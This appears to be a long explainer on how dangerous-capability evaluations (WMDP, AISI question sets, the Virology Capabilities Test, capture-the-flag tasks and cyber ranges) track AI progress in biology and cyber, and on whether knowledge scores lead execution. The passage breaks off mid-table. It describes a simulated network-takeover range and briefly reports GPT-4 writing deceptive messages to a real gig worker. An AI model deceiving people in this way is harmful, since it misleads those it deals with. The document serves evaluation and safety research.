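# Do hazardous-knowledge scores rise before AI agents can carry out biology and cyber tasks?

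## What do these tests measure, and what would it mean for one to lead another?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by coaching them through work on a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests on their new models, as do outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models develop their skills through training on enormous amounts of text, rather than being programmed with them, so developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

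Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers need to know about dangerous abilities before they decide whether to train a model, release it or tighten security around it. They wanted tests to span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could watch models approach a danger threshold, and to be safe to run. Safety is hard to arrange because a test in which a model acts can itself do harm. In an early trial of GPT-4, for example, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a real gig worker.

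Question sets avoid most of this trouble. Specialists write a few hundred questions once, and anyone who has the set can then test each new model with little effort and compare the scores. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) calls question sets the "broadest and most rapid tool" that AISI has. The model answers each question in 100 to 400 words, a second model grades the answer against guidance from experts, and human experts check a sample of the grades. The main risk is that the questions leak and someone trains another model on them.

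There is also a logical reason to start with easy tests. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that a model which does badly on questions about biological weapons is very unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through making one, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much less conclusive. Once models get high scores, evaluators need harder tests, up to what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, has similarly proposed a gradient of "precursory capabilities" that runs from basic skills to dangerous ones and gives warning as models move along it. Both proposals need models to acquire the ability that is easier to test before the dangerous one. We need the record of scores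 to tell whether they do, and by how many months.

### From biology questions to the lab bench

The simplest biology tests are hazardous-knowledge sets, which are fixed lists of questions about facts and methods that could help someone cause mass harm. WMDP, from 2024, is a public example. A harmless question of the same form is "Which compartment of a petunia cell carries its own DNA and passes it on only through the mother plant?" (the chloroplast). If the question comes with four options, a model can also reach the answer by ruling out the wrong ones, which is one reason AISI leans towards open-ended questions.

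Written troubleshooting is closer to lab work. For *LABBench2* (2026), a collection of biology research tasks, experts introduce an error into a protocol (the written recipe for an experiment), such as a wrong incubation temperature. They then describe the failed result, and the model has to identify the error that caused it. *LabCompiler* (2026) doesn't provide a choice of answers, as many earlier tests did. The system must find the error in a protocol, such as 4°C where it should be 37°C, and correct it without changing anything else.

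Writing a protocol requires a plan as well as a diagnosis. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe an AISI test in which the model writes full instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. A good answer puts the new gene into the chloroplast's DNA, which pollen does not normally carry. A grading model uses a rubric to score each answer from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 lacks something essential and would fail in the lab. Pencharz and colleagues estimate that a perfect answer would take a human expert several hours, compared with a few minutes for an ordinary question. They concede that a written task leaves out the trial and error of real experiments.

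In computer-based design tasks, the model works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop. It issues a command, software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next move. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. One example in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA commonly used in genetic engineering. The agent searches online databases for the right fragments, joins them in the right order and produces a text file with the finished sequence. *LABBench2* has similar design tasks, and a program checks the result from end to end.

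The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, makes a similar distinction between tests of whether a model knows how to do something and tests of whether it can carry out the steps independently. It calls both "benchmarks", so a phrase like "biology benchmark score" can refer to either.

A language model can't do lab work itself, so bench tests measure how well people do with its help. In an uplift study, one group works with a model and a control group has only the internet, and both attempt the same task, sometimes for weeks. In a harmless version, beginners might try to grow a culture of a safe bacterium, and evaluators would count how many in each group succeed. Pencharz and colleagues call such studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but also slow and expensive. The result depends on the quality of the model's advice, whether a beginner can use it, and tacit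 knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. So if bench results trail knowledge scores by years, part of the delay may come from the participants' limited skill rather than from the model.

### From security questions to a whole intrusion

Cyber tests have no such complication. The work takes place on computers, and an agent can attempt all of it without a person.

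*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) draws on several sets of knowledge questions, the largest with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security. A harmless example would be how hashing a password differs from encrypting it.

The next kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that human teams also solve in competitions. Solving it means finding a hidden string called the flag. A very easy CTF might be a line of text with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet. In *Cybench* (2024), an agent tackles a CTF by keeping a memory of what it has tried, writing a command, and seeing what happens when a Linux machine runs it. Grading needs no judgement, and the fastest human team's time gives a natural measure of difficulty. The fastest team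 took almost 25 hours on the hardest *Cybench* task.

A CTF tests one skill, or a few, in isolation. An actual intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent can attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a complete takeover is evidence that an agent can take over weakly defended networks, but not much evidence that it can take over well-defended ones.

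The tests also arrived in roughly this order. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a security company that builds evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to hacking competition puzzles (CTFs), then to tasks that isolate one capability, and now to full attack scenarios, as models exhaust the existing tests. Comparing the dates when models first passed each test can therefore mislead. If a cyber range opens two years after a question set, the dates will show a two-year delay even if the same model could have passed both from the beginning. Running old models on new tests corrects for this. AISI's results for its easier CTFs go back to models from November 2022, but its published comparison at the two hardest levels starts with models from August 2025.

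### Measuring the lag

The lag between a knowledge set and an execution task is a difference between two dates:

*Lag = date a model first passes mark B on the execution task − date a model first passes mark A on the knowledge set*

A positive lag means that knowledge came first. The lag depends on the thresholds A and B, and there are at least four reasonable ways to choose them. One is first success, meaning any score better than guessing on the questions, or any task solved. Another is 50%.

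A third is the expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test under stated conditions. Those conditions matter a good deal, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that evaluators must decide whom to test, how long to give them and whether to allow web searches. They also found that when they paid a bonus for each correct answer, some people gave quick wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. Expert baselines can also be low. On AISI's own questions, specialists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model can outscore them with less than 50%.

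The last choice is saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the test's ceiling, which can be below 100% if some questions are flawed. A test on which every leading model scores 5% is therefore stagnant rather than saturated. Matching human performance isn't enough either, because the models may still differ from one another.

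The scores below are invented. In this example, each test has 400 items, guessing scores 25% on the questions, and experts score 45% on the questions and 80% on the tasks.

| Model | Release (month) | Knowledge set | Execution task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| B | 6 | 34% | 0% |
| C | 12 | 52% | 3% |
| D | 18 | 71% | 12% |
| E | 24 | 88% | 36% |
| F | 30 | 90% | 61% |
| G | 36 | 90% | 84% |

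- First success: B beats guessing in month 6 and C solves its first tasks in month 12. The lag is 6 months.
- 50%: C gets there on the questions in month 12, F on the tasks in month 30. The lag is 18 months.
- Expert baseline: C passes the experts on the questions in month 12, G on the tasks in month 36. The lag is 24 months.
- Saturation: the questions stop separating models from E onwards, in month 24. The tasks are still separating them in month 36, so the lag is at least 12 months and has no final value yet.

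For saturation one can do better than eyeballing the column. Akhtar and colleagues take the best score, *s*₁, and the *k*-th best, *s*ₖ, and divide the difference by the noise one would expect from a test with *n* items:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_k}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Using the square root of *n* instead of *n* keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison. Akhtar and colleagues normally use the fifth-best model, but with so few models here, we use the third-best. For the knowledge set, the best and third-best scores are 0.90 and 0.88, which gives *R* ≈ 0.20 and *S* ≈ 0.96. Akhtar and colleagues label *S* values of 0.9 and above very high saturation. For the execution task, the scores are 0.84 and 0.36, and *S* is practically zero.

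Even with the marks fixed, the dates when models reach them can shift with the test conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, to between ten and a thousand times the usual level. Scores on several tests kept climbing, including on cyber tasks, and newer models usually gained more. An evaluator with a tight budget will therefore date success at execution too late, which lengthens the reported lag. Scaffolds have a similar effect. With a better one, AISI got a model to the same 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks using about 13% of the tokens. Larger budgets also raised scores on a very hard question set, so a tight budget can date success on knowledge tests too late as well, which would shorten the reported lag. Short factual questions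 probably have less to gain.

### Three claims that need separating

People who say that knowledge "leads" execution may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one can be useless for another.

The most modest claim is that knowledge scores rose first. Evidence for it would come from giving the same models, including old ones, both tests and finding that knowledge reaches its threshold earlier, whichever reasonable threshold is used. It would count against the claim if a model solved execution tasks while still guessing at the questions, or if the order changed with the threshold. Scores from a single date can't settle the question. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found lower scores on attack-and-defence exercises than on security questions, and they conclude that knowledge does not imply the ability to attack or defend. That may well be right, but a gap in percentage points at one date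 doesn't show how many months apart the two abilities arrive. Some of the gap may also only reflect how hard each test is, since pairing obscure questions with trivial tasks can reverse the order.

A much stronger claim is that knowledge scores had already saturated before execution moved. Evidence for it would be several successive releases that scored near the ceiling on knowledge and near the floor on execution. If the two climbed together, the claim is false. Testing the claim requires a numerical threshold for "moved", because people using different thresholds could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. In the invented table, the first task was solved 12 months before scores on the questions saturated, but scores on the tasks reached 50% six months after.

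The age of the tests also complicates the comparison. Across 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that a test's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, while multiple-choice and open-ended tests showed no visible difference. Question sets are mostly older than cyber ranges, so one might expect them to saturate first even if knowledge had no special connection to execution. A fair comparison would pair tests of similar age and size. The claim is worth testing because a saturated question set no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. In the table, E and G are two points apart on knowledge and 48 apart on execution.

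The most practically important claim is that the gap is regular enough to predict from. A single lag, or one from each field, cannot establish that. The evidence would need to include lags from many pairs of tests, with the marks chosen in advance and a spread that is small relative to the lag itself. Ideally, it would also include a forecast for a new execution task, made before any model passed it. Widely scattered lags would refute the claim. A zero or negative lag would be worse, because the warning would come with the danger or after it. The pace of progress can also change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models then exceeded both trends. A forecaster who projected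 forward a lag measured at the older pace would probably have expected the next success too late.

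## When did models master hazardous-knowledge questions?

Much of the public record comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues released it in March 2024 with their paper *The WMDP Benchmark*. Governments and AI companies kept their own tests private at the time, so other researchers had no shared way to measure hazardous knowledge or to practise removing it from a model. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark*, so both totals are in circulation.

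### Asking about dangerous knowledge without publishing it

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. To avoid this, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into harmless general facts, specialist knowledge, and details that would directly help someone build a weapon, and they took their questions from the middle category. Each question concerns a precursor, neighbour or component of something more dangerous.

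Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged anything that looked too sensitive, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

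This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check whether the public questions were a good stand-in for more sensitive knowledge. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both sets before and after a procedure that stripped out much of its biology knowledge. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar both times. That's decent evidence that the public set tracks more sensitive knowledge, though it comes from one small model and one field. The private questions were also multiple-choice, so the check doesn't show whether a model could help with practical work.

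The cyber part tests more than memory. More than 60% of its questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing attacks. About 880 of them ask the model to interpret assembly code, a function from a program or a packet of network data. A harmless question in the same style might show ten lines of code that average a list of exam marks and ask what happens when the list is empty. Knowing some programming helps, but the model still has to work through the code.

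### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The strongest model Li and colleagues tested was GPT-4, then about a year old. For 2025 and 2026, the most useful series of scores comes from xAI, which makes the Grok models and now does business as SpaceXAI. The scores below come from Li and colleagues, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). Guessing would score 25%.

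| Model | Date of score | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | March 2024 | 63.7% | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2024 | 82.2% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | not reported |

xAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, so refusals should not have held the scores down much. Small differences still mean little. The version of Grok 4 on xAI's website scored one point higher in biology and two points higher in chemistry than the version sold to developers, which is the one in the table. Another company's model may also have reached any of these levels earlier, so the dates are the latest possible ones.

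Cyber scores clearly rose later than biology scores. GPT-4 had covered about three-quarters of the distance between guessing and a perfect score in biology, but only two-fifths in cyber. In August 2025 Grok 4's cyber score was still below GPT-4's biology score from 17 months earlier. By April 2026 the difference between the two subjects had vanished. Over the whole period the cyber score rose by 36 points and the biology score by 9.

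The delay is harder to see at a lower threshold of 50%, because GPT-4 already scored above that on all three parts of WMDP when the benchmark was released. Weaker models show the same order. Zephyr-7B scored well above 50% in biology but below 50% in chemistry and cyber.

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the computer-security questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, and it scored 84.5%. In March 2024, GPT-4 therefore did about as well on ordinary security questions as on WMDP's biology questions, so we can't conclude that models learned about security later than about biology. GPT-4 probably lacked the ability to work through code and raw data. The test format may have made this worse, because GPT-4 had to answer each question straight away, whereas Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. Some of the 36-point rise may therefore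 come from letting the model reason first, which would help much more with a piece of code than with a fact about a virus.

Security researchers have other question sets, including SecEval, CyberMetric and CTIBench. xAI's cards for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 include none of the three, so they don't help show when models mastered them. xAI also points out that very few cybersecurity topics are useful only to attackers, which is a difficulty for any such question set. A high score on WMDP's cyber part therefore partly measures how well a model could help a defender.

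Comparisons with people give an even earlier date for biology and chemistry. xAI lists human baselines of 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry, but none for cyber. In March 2024, GPT-4 scored far above both baselines, and Zephyr-7B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored slightly above both. I would not take Zephyr-7B's scores as evidence that it had expertise in virology.

The questions cover many specialties, which favours a model with broad knowledge over a person who knows one field well. xAI says these baselines probably understate how well experts can do on questions from their own field.

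### Why scores stop near 90%

Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 scored nearly the same in biology, each missing about 115 of the 1,273 questions. If both models are close to the test's ceiling, that ceiling is several percentage points below 100%.

Faulty questions are one likely reason. An answer key can be wrong or out of date, or two options can both be defensible. If the key is wrong on 7% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 93%. A few questions may also depend on a detail from a single paper that no model retained.

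MMLU's virology questions may have this kind of problem. GPT-4 scored 58.2% on them and Zephyr-7B scored 52.4%, a gap of about six points, compared with 26 points on MMLU's college biology questions. GPT-4 surely knew much more virology than Zephyr-7B, so many of the virology questions were probably either flawed or very obscure. Li and colleagues didn't audit the questions, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

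Leaks, by contrast, can raise scores. WMDP's questions and answers have been public since March 2024, so models trained after that may have been trained on them. A model that had memorised the answer key would be marked correct even on the faulty questions. GPT-4's scores are the least likely to be affected because the model was released before the test.

An overall percentage can't distinguish a faulty question from a hard one. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams, tries to do so by looking at which models get which questions right. A common version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

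$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The letter *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, about 0.25 with four options. The letter *a* is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the question's difficulty. Take two invented models, a weaker one with *θ* = 1 and a stronger one with *θ* = 2:

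| Question | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1.5 | 99% | over 99% |
| Hard and well written | 1.5 | 3 | 39% | 86% |
| Hard and badly written | 1.5 | 0.2 | 61% | 64% |

Only the well-written hard question does much to distinguish the two models. Both get the easy one right, and a correct answer to the badly written one is mostly luck.

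The analyst has to estimate *θ*, *a* and *b* from the models' answers. These go in a grid with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Software then searches for the abilities, discriminations and difficulties that make this grid most probable. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones do, its discrimination comes out negative, and someone should check the answer key for a mistake.

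Exam boards can use this method on thousands of students, but there are far fewer models to test, and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. Estimates for a single question can therefore be unreliable, although patterns across hundreds of questions are more reliable.

### What RAND found beneath the averages

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied this method to biology tests for RAND, an American research institute. They wanted to learn what benchmark results reveal about AI's new capabilities. Their analysis, published in August 2026, found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, but others still separate models. It also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

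Models can therefore improve a good deal while the average stays nearly flat. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Every recent model answers 850 correctly, 70 have wrong answer keys, and the other 80 are hard but sound. If a new model gets 60 of the hard ones right and its predecessor got 20, its score on hard questions has tripled, while its overall score has risen only from 87% to 91%. The breakdown is invented, but the overall scores match Grok 4's and Grok 4.20's in biology, and the published percentages don't rule out a change of this kind.

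This matters for the claim that knowledge scores levelled off before models got better at carrying out tasks. The average score on a question set can level off while models are still learning the hardest part of its subject. If execution scores rose in the same months as scores on the hard questions, the long plateau in the average would wrongly suggest that knowledge came first. Testing this would require comparing the same models' scores on the hard questions alone with their execution scores.

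The link to real-world risk is the weaker part of the RAND finding. Ellison and colleagues used a taxonomy to decide which tasks are relevant to risk. That judgment is theoretical, and it doesn't show that success on those tasks predicts success in a laboratory.

Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that RAND's earlier analyses had benchmarked more than 30 language models on biological knowledge. They take some of their WMDP scores and human baselines from one of these analyses, by Dev and colleagues.

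### Is a saturated test still worth running?

In their June 2025 review for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Ho and Berg looked at how eight AI companies test for biological risk. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. WMDP was among the three most common public sets, and Ho and Berg considered it largely saturated by then. Most public biology sets were also largely saturated. Models scored clearly above the expert baselines on these sets, after scoring mostly below them in early 2023. Justen's study of 27 models also documents this rise.

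They object to WMDP mainly because it tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. Many questions reminded them of a science quiz, which they suggest is because Li and colleagues designed the set partly for research on removing knowledge from models. They think the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in the lab, is substantially more informative. Like Karnofsky, they find low scores reassuring and high scores ambiguous, since such tests almost always leave out the complications of real work.

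Li and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly opens by cautioning that although performance on biology benchmarks has improved markedly, what this means for actual risk to society is still unclear.

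Li and colleagues dispute the claim that knowledge doesn't matter because equipment and materials are the real obstacle. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. This is a reasonable case for measuring knowledge in general, but it doesn't show that WMDP still measures it well in the strongest models.

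The best argument for keeping WMDP is that it has other uses. Ho and Berg themselves say that benchmarks are the only evaluations that are easy to compare over time and between companies. Without WMDP, it would be much harder to compare GPT-4 in 2024 with Grok 4.5 in 2026. Outsiders can also look at sample questions and judge what a score means, whereas many private evaluations are published with so little detail that readers have to take the company's word.

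WMDP also still works well on models that score far below the ceiling. Li and colleagues used it to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove specific knowledge. Their method scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and penalises changes to its activity on ordinary text. Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology, close to guessing, and lost only two points on MMLU as a whole. However, it did considerably worse in related subjects, and its score on MMLU's computer-security questions dropped from 84% to 46%.

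Researchers were still using WMDP for this purpose in November 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer unlearning method with Li and colleagues' on two small models, one of them Zephyr-7B, and reports lower biology and cyber scores on both models. A ceiling near 91% does not limit this use of WMDP, because unlearning aims to push scores down towards 25%.

WMDP is still useful for ruling out danger in weaker models and for checking whether unlearning has worked, but another score of 91% adds almost no information about the strongest models.

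### Dates for measuring the lag

In the table below, "by" before a date means the first model to pass the mark did so on or before that date.

| WMDP part | 50% | Human baseline | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | by March 2024 | by March 2024 | by June 2025 on Ho and Berg's judgement; by April 2026 on xAI's scores |
| Chemistry | by March 2024 | by March 2024 | by June 2025 on Ho and Berg's judgement; by April 2026 on xAI's scores, less firmly |
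| Cyber | by March 2024 | no baseline from xAI | unconfirmed; 91% by April 2026 |

The two saturation dates differ because Grok gained four points in biology and seven in chemistry after Ho and Berg's review. Both judgements could be right if other companies' models were already ahead of Grok 4. Saturation is less certain in chemistry than in biology because Grok 4.5 scored nearly three points below Grok 4.20, although a gap that small on 408 questions could easily be chance. SpaceXAI's July 2026 card gives no WMDP score for cyber, so there is no second result near 91% to confirm a plateau.

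The March 2024 dates show when the models were tested, not when they first became able to pass these thresholds. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and could presumably have passed the same thresholds then. The lag from March 2024 to a firmly dated success on an execution task is therefore a minimum, and the true lag could be longer by a year or more.

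## How soon did biology troubleshooting, protocol writing and computer-based design follow?

AISI, which ran every kind of biology test itself, provides the clearest dates. Its trends report compares models released between 2022 and October 2025 with people who have a PhD or similar professional experience.

| AISI's test | Mark to pass | First model to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts' 38% | Start of 2024 |
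| Troubleshooting questions in text | Experts' 44% in biology | Mid-2024 |
| Writing a protocol | 5 out of 10 for feasibility | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions with images | Experts' 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |
| Designing a plasmid from start to finish | A correct final sequence | None by October 2025 |

Text troubleshooting followed the open-ended questions by about six months, protocol writing by almost a year and image troubleshooting by about 18 months. Models still couldn't design a whole plasmid after 21 months. Each lag would be most of a year longer if counted from WMDP, because GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored far above xAI's human baseline in biology.

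### Six months from knowledge to troubleshooting

The six-month lag may partly reflect what the experts were good at, rather than a weakness in the models. The experts did better on biology troubleshooting (44%) than on biology questions in general (38%), so a model that scored 41% on both would have beaten them on the general questions but not on troubleshooting. In chemistry, the experts did worse on troubleshooting (38%) than on the whole set (48%), so models could easily have passed them in the opposite order. The lag is also less reliable because the two scores overlap. AISI's troubleshooting questions are part of its larger biology and chemistry sets, which have more than 280 questions each.

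In AISI's tests, knowledge and troubleshooting scores rose together, and knowledge scores were still rising when models passed the experts on troubleshooting. AISI reports that the models' biology knowledge scores were 40% below the experts' in 2022 and 60% above them in 2025. The experts scored 38%, so the models rose from roughly 23% to 61%, and more than 20 points of that rise came after the start of 2024. The best troubleshooting scores were almost 90% above the experts', a score of about 83%.

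AISI is still checking how reliable its grading models are. A grader that scores answers slightly too high could move a crossing date by some months, but it could hardly produce a lead of 90%.

### Protocols, photographs and plasmids

AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the lab support a PhD researcher gives. Protocol writing is a step closer to that kind of support. AISI also had a selection of the models' protocols tested in a wet lab, a physical lab that handles liquids and living cells, and they proved feasible. This links the protocol scores to physical results, which most written tests don't do.

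AISI also ran an uplift study in which non-experts wrote virology protocols. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with a model than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The same ratio would fit a rise from 5% to 20% of participants, or from 20% to 54%. Either would be a large effect, but the share of beginners able to write a feasible protocol with a model would be very different.

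Each image question pairs a photograph with a short description of the problem, as a beginner might when asking for help. The questions cover tasks such as identifying colonies in a petri dish, spotting contamination and reading an instrument. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' advice was far worse than a PhD student's. Models had passed the experts on text troubleshooting a year earlier, so they probably lacked skill at interpreting pictures rather than knowledge of biology.

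Models failed at a different point in plasmid design. In the easier version of AISI's test, the agent gets database keys for the DNA fragments it needs. In the harder version, it has to work out which fragments to look for and where. By 2025, models could retrieve the fragments even in the harder version, but they often failed to carry the long task through to a finished design, for instance because they joined the fragments in the wrong order.

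### The same models on older and newer tests

AISI keeps its questions private and doesn't name the models in its charts, so outsiders can more easily examine the comparison in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025). Justen ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. Because every model was run on the same tests, the age of a test doesn't distort the order in which scores rose.

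Scores on PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP leveled off well below 100%, which Justen attributes to saturation and to errors in the questions. On the text-only part of the more practical Virology Capabilities Test, the top score more than quadrupled. Several models matched or beat experts on CloningScenarios, a set of written problems about planning work with DNA.

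This is good evidence that scores on tests of general knowledge stop rising while scores on tests of practical knowledge still improve. It is weaker evidence about timing, because scores that had flattened by April 2025 may have done so long before or only just then. The fourfold rise is also partly due to the test's format. Guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so a fourfold rise from there would require a perfect score. Scores on the virology test can start much lower, which leaves room for a larger proportional rise.

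Justen also found that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much, but that built-in extended reasoning, which o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have, usually helped. Models with this ability only appeared in late 2024, so it may explain part of the later rise on practical questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a lab situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

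A harmless question of this form might describe a sourdough starter that stopped rising after the baker moved it to a colder kitchen and switched to heavily chlorinated water. The statements could be that cold slows yeast, that chlorine can harm microbes, that extra salt would speed up fermentation, and that a starter that has stopped rising must be dead. A test-taker must select the first two and reject the others to earn the point.

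With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ possible selections, so a random guess succeeds once in 16 times with four statements and once in 1,024 times with ten. The scoring also makes good performance look poor. Suppose that every question has six statements, and that someone judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = p^6$$

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a person who judges 78% of the statements correctly would score only about 22%. At 87%, the score would be 43%, and at 92% it would be 61%. Those scores are close to the results for human experts, OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and the best OpenAI model in November 2026, respectively. The models do outperform the experts, but this method makes their lead look larger than it would if each statement were scored separately.

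OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, answering questions from their own specialties with internet access. When the test came out, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

Models had reached the level of a typical expert well before that. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio reports that GPT-4o matched the median expert virologist in their own narrow field. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the test existed. AISI's separate questions give nearly the same date for text troubleshooting, so mid-2024 is a fairly reliable estimate.

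The more recent scores come from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About the median expert's |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
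| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert who had taken the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models matched the median expert in 2024 but didn't beat all the experts until almost two years later, in 2026, so a claim that models "passed the experts" on this test could refer to either year.

A model might spot true statements in this format from their wording. SecureBio has since written VCT-v2, which makes such shortcuts harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, practically the same as on the original. Shortcuts probably don't explain much of the recent scores.

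Even so, the VCT tests written troubleshooting. A person at the bench has to notice the problem, decide which details matter, try a remedy and see whether it works. In the VCT, the question already describes the problem and the relevant details, the statements include the right answer, and the model replies once. The questions draw on tacit knowledge, but only the part a virologist can put into words.

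Scores for the most specialized knowledge haven't levelled off either. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on facts known to only a handful of specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra then scored 61.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse on this test while improving on the VCT, so scores for rare knowledge and troubleshooting sometimes moved in opposite directions in 2026.

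### Why two troubleshooting tests disagree

OpenAI uses four written tests to help judge whether a model could give a beginner meaningful help with a known biological threat. They are the VCT, an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and TroubleshootingBench. GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 results show how much "passing the experts" depends on the test.

| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Score as marked | Score if refusals count as correct |
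|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
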